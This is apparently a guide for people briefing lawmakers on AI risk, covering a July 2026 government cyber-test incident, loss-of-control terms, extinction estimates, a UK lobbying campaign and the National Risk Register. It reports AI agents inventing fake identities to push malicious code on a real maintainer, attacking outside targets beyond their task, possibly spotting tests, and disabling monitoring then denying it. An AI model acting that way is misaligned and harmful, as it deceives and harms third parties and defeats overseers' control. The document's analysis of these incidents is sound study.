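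People can also influence the result by choosing how to divide up the problem. Ten necessary steps with a 90% chance each give a total of only 35%, so someone can lower the number by adding steps that sound almost certain, or raise it by adding routes to the outcome. A politician who sees a calculation like this should ask whether every step is necessary and whether the routes are really separate.

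### What happened in the July 2026 test

The best-documented recent case of AI agents acting outside their instructions comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI set agents a cybersecurity exercise to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, testers ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

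In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters.

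He has a point about the attacks on outside targets, but the conditions do not explain everything. AISI reports that agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly. Nobody had asked them to deceive anyone either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found the unsanctioned behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, so it happened repeatedly, but in a minority of runs.

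It is less clear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. During the attack it referred to them as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued the attack in every replay they observed with all 16 pieces added, even though, when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

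The researchers suggest that the model was engaging in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it carry on with the task. They are more cautious about why, because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained it. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the same team built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8, another Claude model, in 8%. Two models never did. The researchers designed the scenarios to resemble the incident, so these percentages are not estimates of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

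It is easy to exaggerate what happened in the test. Saying that an AI escaped from a government laboratory would be false, because the agents already had internet access and none tried to break out of the test environment. There is also not enough evidence to say that an AI knowingly attacked people. Defenders of the technology can exaggerate too, for example by saying that the agents only did what their testers told them to.

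Even careful organisations let their wording drift towards stronger claims. In August, AISI wrote that its investigation had "not identified any resulting real-world harm". By October, AISI (2026) was writing that "no real-world harm was caused". Two more months of checking may have justified the stronger claim, but someone briefing a politician should use the August wording unless they know what those checks found.

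### Rewriting a warning

The paragraph below turns a typical abstract warning, "Advanced AI could slip out of human control, with catastrophic consequences," into something a committee could use. Each factual claim has one of three labels. "Observed" means somebody recorded it. "Inferred" means a reasonable conclusion from the record, though other explanations are possible. "Conjectured" means it has not happened and depends on assumptions about the future.

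> In July 2026 the AI Security Institute set AI agents a hacking exercise, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters (observed). In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations (observed). One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support it. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has not identified any resulting harm (observed). The agent probably acted this way to finish its task, since nobody had told it to deceive anyone (inferred). A more capable agent with the same access would be more likely to succeed (inferred). Within two years, an agent doing routine work for a company could, before anyone noticed, damage software that hospitals and banks rely on (conjectured). The committee must decide whether organisations that give agents open internet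 access should have to monitor them while they work.

The paragraph names a system, a mechanism, possible victims, a period and a decision. The decision has no label because it is a proposal rather than a factual claim, and a member can accept every factual claim and still think monitoring would cost too much.

Some evidence supports the claim about more capable agents. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at why models in their scenarios stopped short of an attack. Mythos 5's stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, whereas some other models' reasons were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops only because of practical obstacles may go further when it has more skill or an easier target.

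The step from the test to the hospitals has the least support. Companies normally use models with the developers' filters on, and in August AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But Järviniemi and colleagues mention comparable incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, so the conjecture has some basis. The "two years" is a guess and is labelled as one for the committee.

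People on both sides of the argument could object to this paragraph. Someone worried about extinction could say that it turns the end of humanity into a problem with software updates, and that a committee might require monitoring and then consider the matter closed. They could add a sentence saying that a much more capable system might evade every attempt to stop it and eventually cause the death of all humans. That sentence would also need the label "conjectured", and a committee member could fairly ask what steps would lead from evasion to extinction.

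Observed facts can lend credibility to the conjecture that follows them, because a run of true sentences encourages people to trust the next one. The labels may help, but a busy minister may not remember them. A speaker can test this by asking the minister's aide to repeat the warning. If the aide says that AI has attacked a hospital, the warning has failed to separate conjecture from fact.

### Three degrees of losing control

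The phrase "loss of control" causes similar confusion, because people use it for anything from a disobedient chatbot to human extinction. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. It compared these by severity (how many people they would harm and how badly) and persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm once it had begun). It then proposed three degrees of loss of control.

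*Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the threshold of economic damage that the US government uses to identify national-level events. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but not impossible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, which Apollo takes to mean human extinction.

Using these terms, a speaker can replace "The July test shows that we are losing control of AI" with "The behaviour in the July test was at most a deviation. We are asking you to prepare for a bounded loss of control, such as an agent disabling hospital software across the country. Some researchers also fear a strict loss of control, which has no precedent." The three claims are now separate, so a politician can accept the first two and reject the third.

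Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, could have given an answer like this when a parliamentarian asked him to define loss of control. Apollo Research argues that laws and emergency plans should specify the degree of loss of control. Otherwise governments may overreact to minor failures or prepare too little for serious ones.

The scheme's three degrees do not fit every outcome well. If people survived but AI systems permanently made all the important decisions, the outcome would not be extinction, but nobody could contain it either. The middle degree is also very wide, covering everything from a costly national emergency to a disaster just short of extinction. Many people, including those who define loss of control by how hard control is to regain, would not call a deviation a loss of control. The terms describe only how bad an outcome would be, so a speaker still has to say how likely it is.

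### How far apart are the estimates of extinction?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

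Larger groups have usually given lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) put it at 0.38%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 5%, but that covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Both predate today's systems, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

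Hinton's upper figure is about 50 times the median superforecaster's. Averaging the numbers would not help much, because they cover different events and periods. Neither group has a track record that shows whose estimate is more reliable, since superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a year or two, and AI researchers are known for building systems rather than predicting their effects on society.

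Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI show politicians that many informed people do not consider the risk negligible, and that informed people disagree widely about its size. But the estimates can't establish that extinction is, say, 20 times as likely as a flood in the same briefing pack, because the flood figure comes from river records and the extinction figure comes from judgment. A speaker who quotes an estimate should therefore say whose it is, what event and period it covers, and how far other estimates differ.

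It also helps if speakers explain what they mean by a probability. Axios points out that, inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside are more likely to take it as a measured risk. "I cannot rule this out, and if you made me choose a number I would say 10%" is clumsier than "there is a 10% chance", but closer to what many researchers mean.

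Listeners can also mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.) He added that most people could then die. His forecast could be right even if the overall chance of disaster is small, provided that people are unlikely to build superintelligence this way.

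### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers may leave out this sort of qualification for fear of sounding weak. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a range around it or a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

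People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements that the true figure could be higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust less, perhaps because a range suggests that someone has estimated the possible error.

These results are moderately reassuring for people who brief politicians about AI, but the participants were members of the public reading about quantities that statisticians measure routinely. A range of 0.4% to 20% for human extinction may look like ignorance, even though a range of 3.7% to 4.1% for unemployment looks competent. A politician who is about to meet a rival expert may also react worse to hesitation than a newspaper reader would.

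Even so, hiding the range would be risky, because another witness can easily reveal it. It is probably most useful to state exactly what is uncertain. A minister who hears "We do not know how often this happens outside tests" knows what further work to commission. "There is considerable uncertainty in this area" is too vague to help, and it resembles the verbal statements that reduced trust in the experiments.

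### The evidence dilemma

Politicians face an "evidence dilemma" because they must often decide while the risks are still uncertain. Waiting can leave a country exposed to serious harm, but Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

Waiting doesn't always bring better evidence, which makes the dilemma harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. The follow-up to the July test had a similar problem. In just 2% of the simulated runs, Mythos 5's written reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test. Newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly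 stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

A minister who waits for clearer results may therefore find next year's tests harder to interpret than this year's. This weakens the case for waiting and is a reason to invest in better tests. It does not show that the danger is large, because a test that nobody can interpret is not evidence of either good or bad behaviour.

Acting in haste also has drawbacks. If ministers had responded to the July test by banning internet access in all such exercises, they would have removed the conditions in which AISI discovered the behaviour. AISI decided instead to build finer controls on what agents can reach, require a justification each time it grants internet access, and monitor the agents while they work.

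A speaker can make early action less risky by saying in advance what would change the recommendation. The committee in the rewritten briefing could require monitoring for two years and ask companies to report every case in which an agent acts against outsiders. If companies with good monitoring report almost none, members would have grounds to relax the rule. If agents act against outsiders even with the developers' filters on, the briefing's sentence about hospitals and banks will need stronger wording. Some precautions make sense at almost any probability, but this one costs money, so the committee should know what result would persuade it to end the requirement.

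## What happened when lawmakers were briefed on extinction risk from AI?

The fullest record of politicians hearing about extinction risk comes from Leticia García Martínez, a campaigner who briefed them and who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. She described her first briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, published in May 2025, and extended the account to February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

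Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians themselves and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Over 100 parliamentarians supported a statement that mentions extinction, although the people ControlAI consulted beforehand had expected none to do so. It is much less clear how many supported it because of the briefings.

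### What the lawmakers knew

Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot occasionally, for instance to help with a speech. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" and that the recipes were not very good.

Few lawmakers' offices have anyone who could find out more about AI's risks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. Several MPs and aides said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks from somebody else.

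García Martínez first approached parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction, and more of them accepted a 45-minute briefing than she expected. She doesn't say how many declined or never replied.

### The briefing, step by step

The briefing opens by citing the signatories of a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

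García Martínez argues that if a policy adviser says AI could cause extinction, the listener will ask "How so?", and the adviser lacks the standing to answer convincingly. She therefore hands parliamentarians the list of signatories, explains who the main ones are, and waits while they read it. Some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She then says that the names surprised her too and made her wonder what was behind the concern, which she goes on to explain.

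The names on the statement are a good reason to spend 45 minutes on the subject. They are weaker evidence that extinction is likely, because the statement gives no probability and does not describe how extinction would happen, and other experts disagree with it.

Some parliamentarians reply that the chief executives are advertising, since a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but answers that Hinton and Bengio have issued the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some AI company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak out. This is a good answer to the charge that all the warnings are commercial, but it does not make the chief executives' signatures more trustworthy or rule out that scientists without a commercial motive are wrong.

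Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary who has endorsed the campaign, thinks the chief executives now have the opposite incentive. He writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that they "prefer to cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation. Both explanations could be right at different times, because a frightening forecast may attract investors when regulation is distant and become a liability when legislators start drafting bills.

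The next step is to explain how developers train AI, before describing what might go wrong. García Martínez uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from patterns in large amounts of data, and inspecting it tells its developers little about how it works. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that when a system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. Without this explanation, they might think that an AI could scheme only if a programmer intended it to, or if it were conscious or evil.

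The phrase is easy to remember, but it leaves out how much developers control. They choose the data and decide which behaviour to reward, so a listener who hears only "grown" could conclude that nobody is responsible for the result.

She then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies must run trials in several phases, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. One difference is that engineers know how to calculate the strength of a bridge, whereas nobody yet knows how to prove that a very advanced AI system is safe. A legal duty to prove it could therefore amount to a ban. ControlAI would welcome that for superintelligence, but a politician who agrees that AI should follow "the same rules as aircraft" might not realise that this could mean a ban.

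The fourth step is an experiment, usually Apollo Research's 2024 study of scheming, which García Martínez can show in a video of under two minutes. The researchers gave models a goal and let them discover that their developers planned to interfere with it. Some models tried to disable the monitoring, and some later denied what they had done. In most tests, the researchers told the model to pursue its goal above everything else. A briefing that leaves out the test conditions makes the result sound more alarming than it was, as with AISI's test in July 2026.

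Finally, García Martínez asks only for public support for ControlAI's statement. A parliamentarian once interrupted her to ask what they could do, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She is now clearer about her request and mentions the next steps earlier in the conversation. A single member cannot stop a company from training a model, but can sign a statement, ask a minister a question or introduce a colleague.

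She also limits the technical detail, because parliamentarians who sign have to defend their decision to colleagues and constituents, and they can't give a compelling pitch from nice people as their reason.

### What the signatures show

About one in three lawmakers in the first 70 or so briefings backed the statement. When ControlAI had shown the text to some staff and MPs beforehand, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them.

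The prediction was that nobody would sign, so even a few dozen signatures refute it, whatever else influenced the signatories. The signatures do not show that the word "extinction" helped. To test that, ControlAI would have had to offer some parliamentarians the same statement without the word, and García Martínez reports no such trial. She says that she needs much more evidence to change a message she cares about deeply than to change a minor point. That may be a good quality in a campaigner, but it means she could have kept the message even if a better one was available.

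ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also asks for less than its reputation suggests. The first of its three short paragraphs says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They have said so, whether or not they are right. The second praises specialised AI and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

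García Martínez treats a signature as acknowledging the concern that AI could cause extinction. But a member who worries about security and thinks extinction very unlikely could also sign the statement as worded. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) describes the campaign as asking the government to keep an existing commitment. Government backbenchers will usually find that easier to support than a new demand.

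### How much of the growth came from the briefings?

The first few supporters were the hardest to win, because they had no colleagues to follow and felt they were taking a bigger risk. The number of supporters then rose steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50 as García Martínez gave more briefings. After that it rose faster, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents used ControlAI's email tool to contact their MPs.

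By December 2025, more than 100 Westminster MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures were supporters, Booth (2025) reported in *Scores of parliamentarians push for curbs on most powerful AI*. The number had passed 125 by July 2026, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI also lists more than 30 supporters in Canada and says it has briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries.

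Dividing 100 supporters by 126 briefings gives 79%, which is not a reliable success rate because some supporters may have come by other routes, such as constituents' emails or briefings by García Martínez's colleagues. She says that public statements by supporters also drew in people whom ControlAI had never contacted. If one in three lawmakers had continued to sign after a briefing, 126 briefings would have produced about 42 supporters. The rest must have come by these other routes or from a higher success rate in later meetings.

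Even the one-in-three figure has no comparison group. If, hypothetically, one in four parliamentarians would have signed after reading a two-line email, the briefings would have made little difference. The people who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation. García Martínez, whose job is to win supporters, also kept the record herself. She kept about 80% of her pitch constant and experimented with the rest, so parliamentarians in 2024 and 2026 did not hear quite the same briefing.

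In her accounts, she guards somewhat against wishful thinking by counting only actions, such as signing, making an introduction or sponsoring an event, because she knows that parliamentarians are polite and rarely call a meeting a waste of time. Some supporters did much more than sign. In December 2025 MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence, which takes more conviction than adding a name to a list. In January 2026 members raised the danger in two House of Lords debates.

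AI was also getting more news coverage over the same period. García Martínez mentions two outside causes, sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development. Later, between February and July 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities, and an OpenAI agent left its secure area during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the newest supporters might have signed without a briefing.

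García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party mattered less than their background, such as experience in computer science or with environmental problems. That cross-party agreement may not last. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff note in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that American AI policy also looked bipartisan at first.

### From a signature to a law

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit people from developing or operating superintelligent systems. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to back it, but the government said it did not support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Fewer people signed the letter than the earlier statement, and they asked for much more. But the letter's signatories are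 all MPs and peers, while the statement's 125 include members of devolved legislatures, so the difference in numbers does not show how many of the statement's supporters rejected a ban.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to train the most advanced language models. John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, said this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material, but that is not a ban. Breese (2026) reports both views in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

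Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports ControlAI's statement, planned to call for binding rules on advanced AI in a Commons debate on 26 October, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). In November he was preparing to lead what his local paper called the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

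The September letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. He later proposed the Manchester Compact, which does not include the ban the campaigners wanted. The campaign was only one of several pressures on Burnham. Breese points to Jacob Coxon's resignation and to reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The campaign may have helped by ensuring that dozens of legislators already understood the issue when these stories broke.

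### Should a speaker start with present harms?

Research on the public mostly favours starting with harms that people already know about. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports that when Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages, existential risk performed worst of all the themes in every demographic group.

The blog post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the same case with newer evidence. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Each participant read about one of several harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14, the lowest of any harm tested.

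The post adds that about 300 people came to the largest protest held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures. This is a poor comparison, and weaker evidence than the trial, because attending a protest takes much longer than signing a petition.

The post nevertheless accepts that ControlAI's extinction message worked on parliamentarians. A message can fail on a leaflet but work in a private briefing, because a member of the public who reads about extinction has no obvious way to prevent it, whereas a parliamentarian can ask questions in a 45-minute briefing and then use the public platform that comes with the job.

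Focus groups in the United States suggest that another option is to start with present harms and build up to extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends moving from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to emerging ones, then to future catastrophe and then to specific rules. In its July groups, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, and participants began to find catastrophe plausible.

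If the same is true of politicians, ControlAI's list of famous names may work less well on conservatives than an account of something an AI system has done. But these were small groups of voters, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not explain the whole effect. People briefing politicians may get more use from another finding, that participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

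### Should a speaker call it a security threat?

National security is the other common alternative, although ControlAI's statement already uses it. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign in July 2026, wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Browne compares superintelligence to nuclear war, but says a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself or resist being shut down. He adds that before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated that it was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, whereas AI scientists cannot offer that kind of reassurance.

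Both of them treat security as a way to discuss extinction with people who think in terms of threats and defence. It makes the danger an obvious responsibility for the government departments and officials who already plan for disasters. But it can also lead a politician to the opposite policy, because one response to a security threat is to build the technology before a rival does. Berger told Ahmed that she wanted both guardrails and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. There is no evidence here that politicians respond better or worse to security than to extinction.

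### Experiments on elected politicians

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned elected politicians to hear different messages about extinction or loss of control over AI. Surveys of policymakers' views on AI are also rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars.

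The closest experiment is by Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics.

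The researchers measured whether anyone clicked a link, registered for a webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

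This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than ControlAI's, because the emails were assigned at random. But its outcome is much weaker, because a click shows only curiosity and may have come from an aide. The stories were about rivalry with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Both concerned past or current events, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release. The results therefore suggest that a story will not put legislators off, but the study did not test a story about extinction.

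A better test would randomize the briefings. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about proposals before them, which makes it possible to compare their support with that of colleagues who received nothing. ControlAI could do something similar with its next 100 invitations by opening half the briefings with the 2023 signatories and half with a present harm, then asking everyone to sign the same text. It would need to record refusals as well as signatures. A sample this small would reveal only a large difference, but no one currently knows whether there is one.

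### The House roundtable of April 2026

Members of the US Congress themselves raised the risk of extinction from AI at a roundtable on 16 April 2026. A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee had invited company executives, academics and policy specialists to discuss AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes what followed.

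Most members began with more immediate problems. James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked about AI-generated pornography of real people, and Yassamin Ansari raised energy use and the war with Iran. Eric Burlison admiringly compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Many members were also anxious about Mythos, which Anthropic had recently announced.

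Then Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Hodan Omaar works, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he said the federal government should fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

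Crane asked his question in a meeting largely about the present harms of AI, which is weak evidence that politicians can worry about present harms and extinction risk at once. It also suggests that news about a real system can prompt such a question without a campaigner's help. But this was one meeting, and its members had chosen to spend the day on AI.

Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible guardrails. The account mentions no agreed next step. It might have helped to ask for one thing, as ControlAI does. Funding for safety research would have been an obvious choice, since even the witness who dismissed the risk of extinction wanted it.

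## How does a national risk register work?

A politician who takes a danger seriously may ask whether it is already on the government's list of national risks. Britain's list is the National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and is mainly for businesses, charities and officials who plan for emergencies. It has 95 risks, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

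Most entries have an owner, a scenario and a position on a grid of likelihood against impact. The pandemic entry, for example, ranks among the most serious. Officials rate the impact of a pandemic as catastrophic and put its likelihood at 5–25% over five years.

### From a proposal to a plan

The process starts when a department proposes a risk. An internal UK Government guide, published by the Covid-19 Inquiry, describes how this worked when officials looked only two years ahead. The department made a written case with evidence. A steering group from across government then considered whether the risk had consequences that no other entry covered, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would probably fall on the grid.

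To qualify for the register, an accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, officials needed credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable. They kept risks that fell short "under review". A risk could fall short because there was too little evidence to assess it. Requiring evidence is sensible for a document that officials have to defend, but it most disadvantages hypothetical risks, which have no track record. Pandemics have happened often enough to avoid this problem.

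The department that owns the risk then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which must be challenging but plausible. Every department does this so that officials do not compare the worst possible flood with a mild heatwave. The 2026 pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care, that 2.5% would die, and that the emergency would last at least nine months. Together, these figures imply roughly 1.4 million hospital patients and 860,000 deaths in a population of about 69 million.

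Next, the owner estimates how likely the scenario is. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes two methods. For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, they assess attackers' intent and capability and how vulnerable the targets are. They look only two years ahead because these threats change faster.

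The owner also assesses the scenario's impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations, and public behaviour (which includes outrage). Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine the seven into one overall score. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the many impact measures from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023).

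| Score | Likelihood in the assessment period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The 2026 edition uses the same likelihood bands. Its impact scale is probably unchanged too, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" risk in the new edition as one with up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

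Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the assessment, looking for weak evidence and inconsistent scoring. Officials give each score a confidence rating. On the entry's page, lines extending from its dot on the grid show the uncertainty.

Even with this checking, a score depends on which scenario officials assess. The UK Health Security Agency also uses worst-case scenarios over five years, in the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025). The agency put the chance of a pandemic of influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, one band higher than in the register, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. It may have been assessing a less severe pandemic, since a mild one is more likely than one that makes half the country ill.

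The final step is planning. Under the older guide, officials usually wrote specific plans for risks that were both likely and severe, and decided case by case whether to do so for severe but unlikely ones. They covered the rest with generic plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. The government now tests its readiness for the worst-case scenarios across 23 "response capabilities", according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and health providers, write registers for their own areas. The health service uses the national register to guide its emergency preparedness assessments, according to NHS England's *Risk management*.

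### What the likelihood bands mean

People often think of rare events in terms of a yearly chance, so it helps to convert. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in five years is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9%. That is just inside the 1–5% band. A yearly chance of 1.1% gives 5.4%, which is in the next band up. Going the other way, a 5–25% chance of a pandemic over five years is equivalent to a yearly chance of between about 1% and 5.6%.

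Attacks are assessed over two years and accidents over five, which makes an attack look less likely than an equally likely accident. An attack with a 4% chance over two years gets a likelihood score of 3. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 9.7%, and an accident with that chance would score 4 and appear in a different column of the grid. Officials have a reason for using a shorter period for attacks, but anyone comparing a cyberattack with a flood needs to allow for the difference in periods.

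The lowest band is also much wider than the others. Bands 2, 3 and 4 each cover a fivefold range. If the old entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year still applies, the lowest band runs from about 0.005% to 0.2% over five years, a fortyfold range. A politician who sees a likelihood score of 1 therefore learns that officials consider the risk remote, but learns very little about how remote it is.

### Acute and chronic risks

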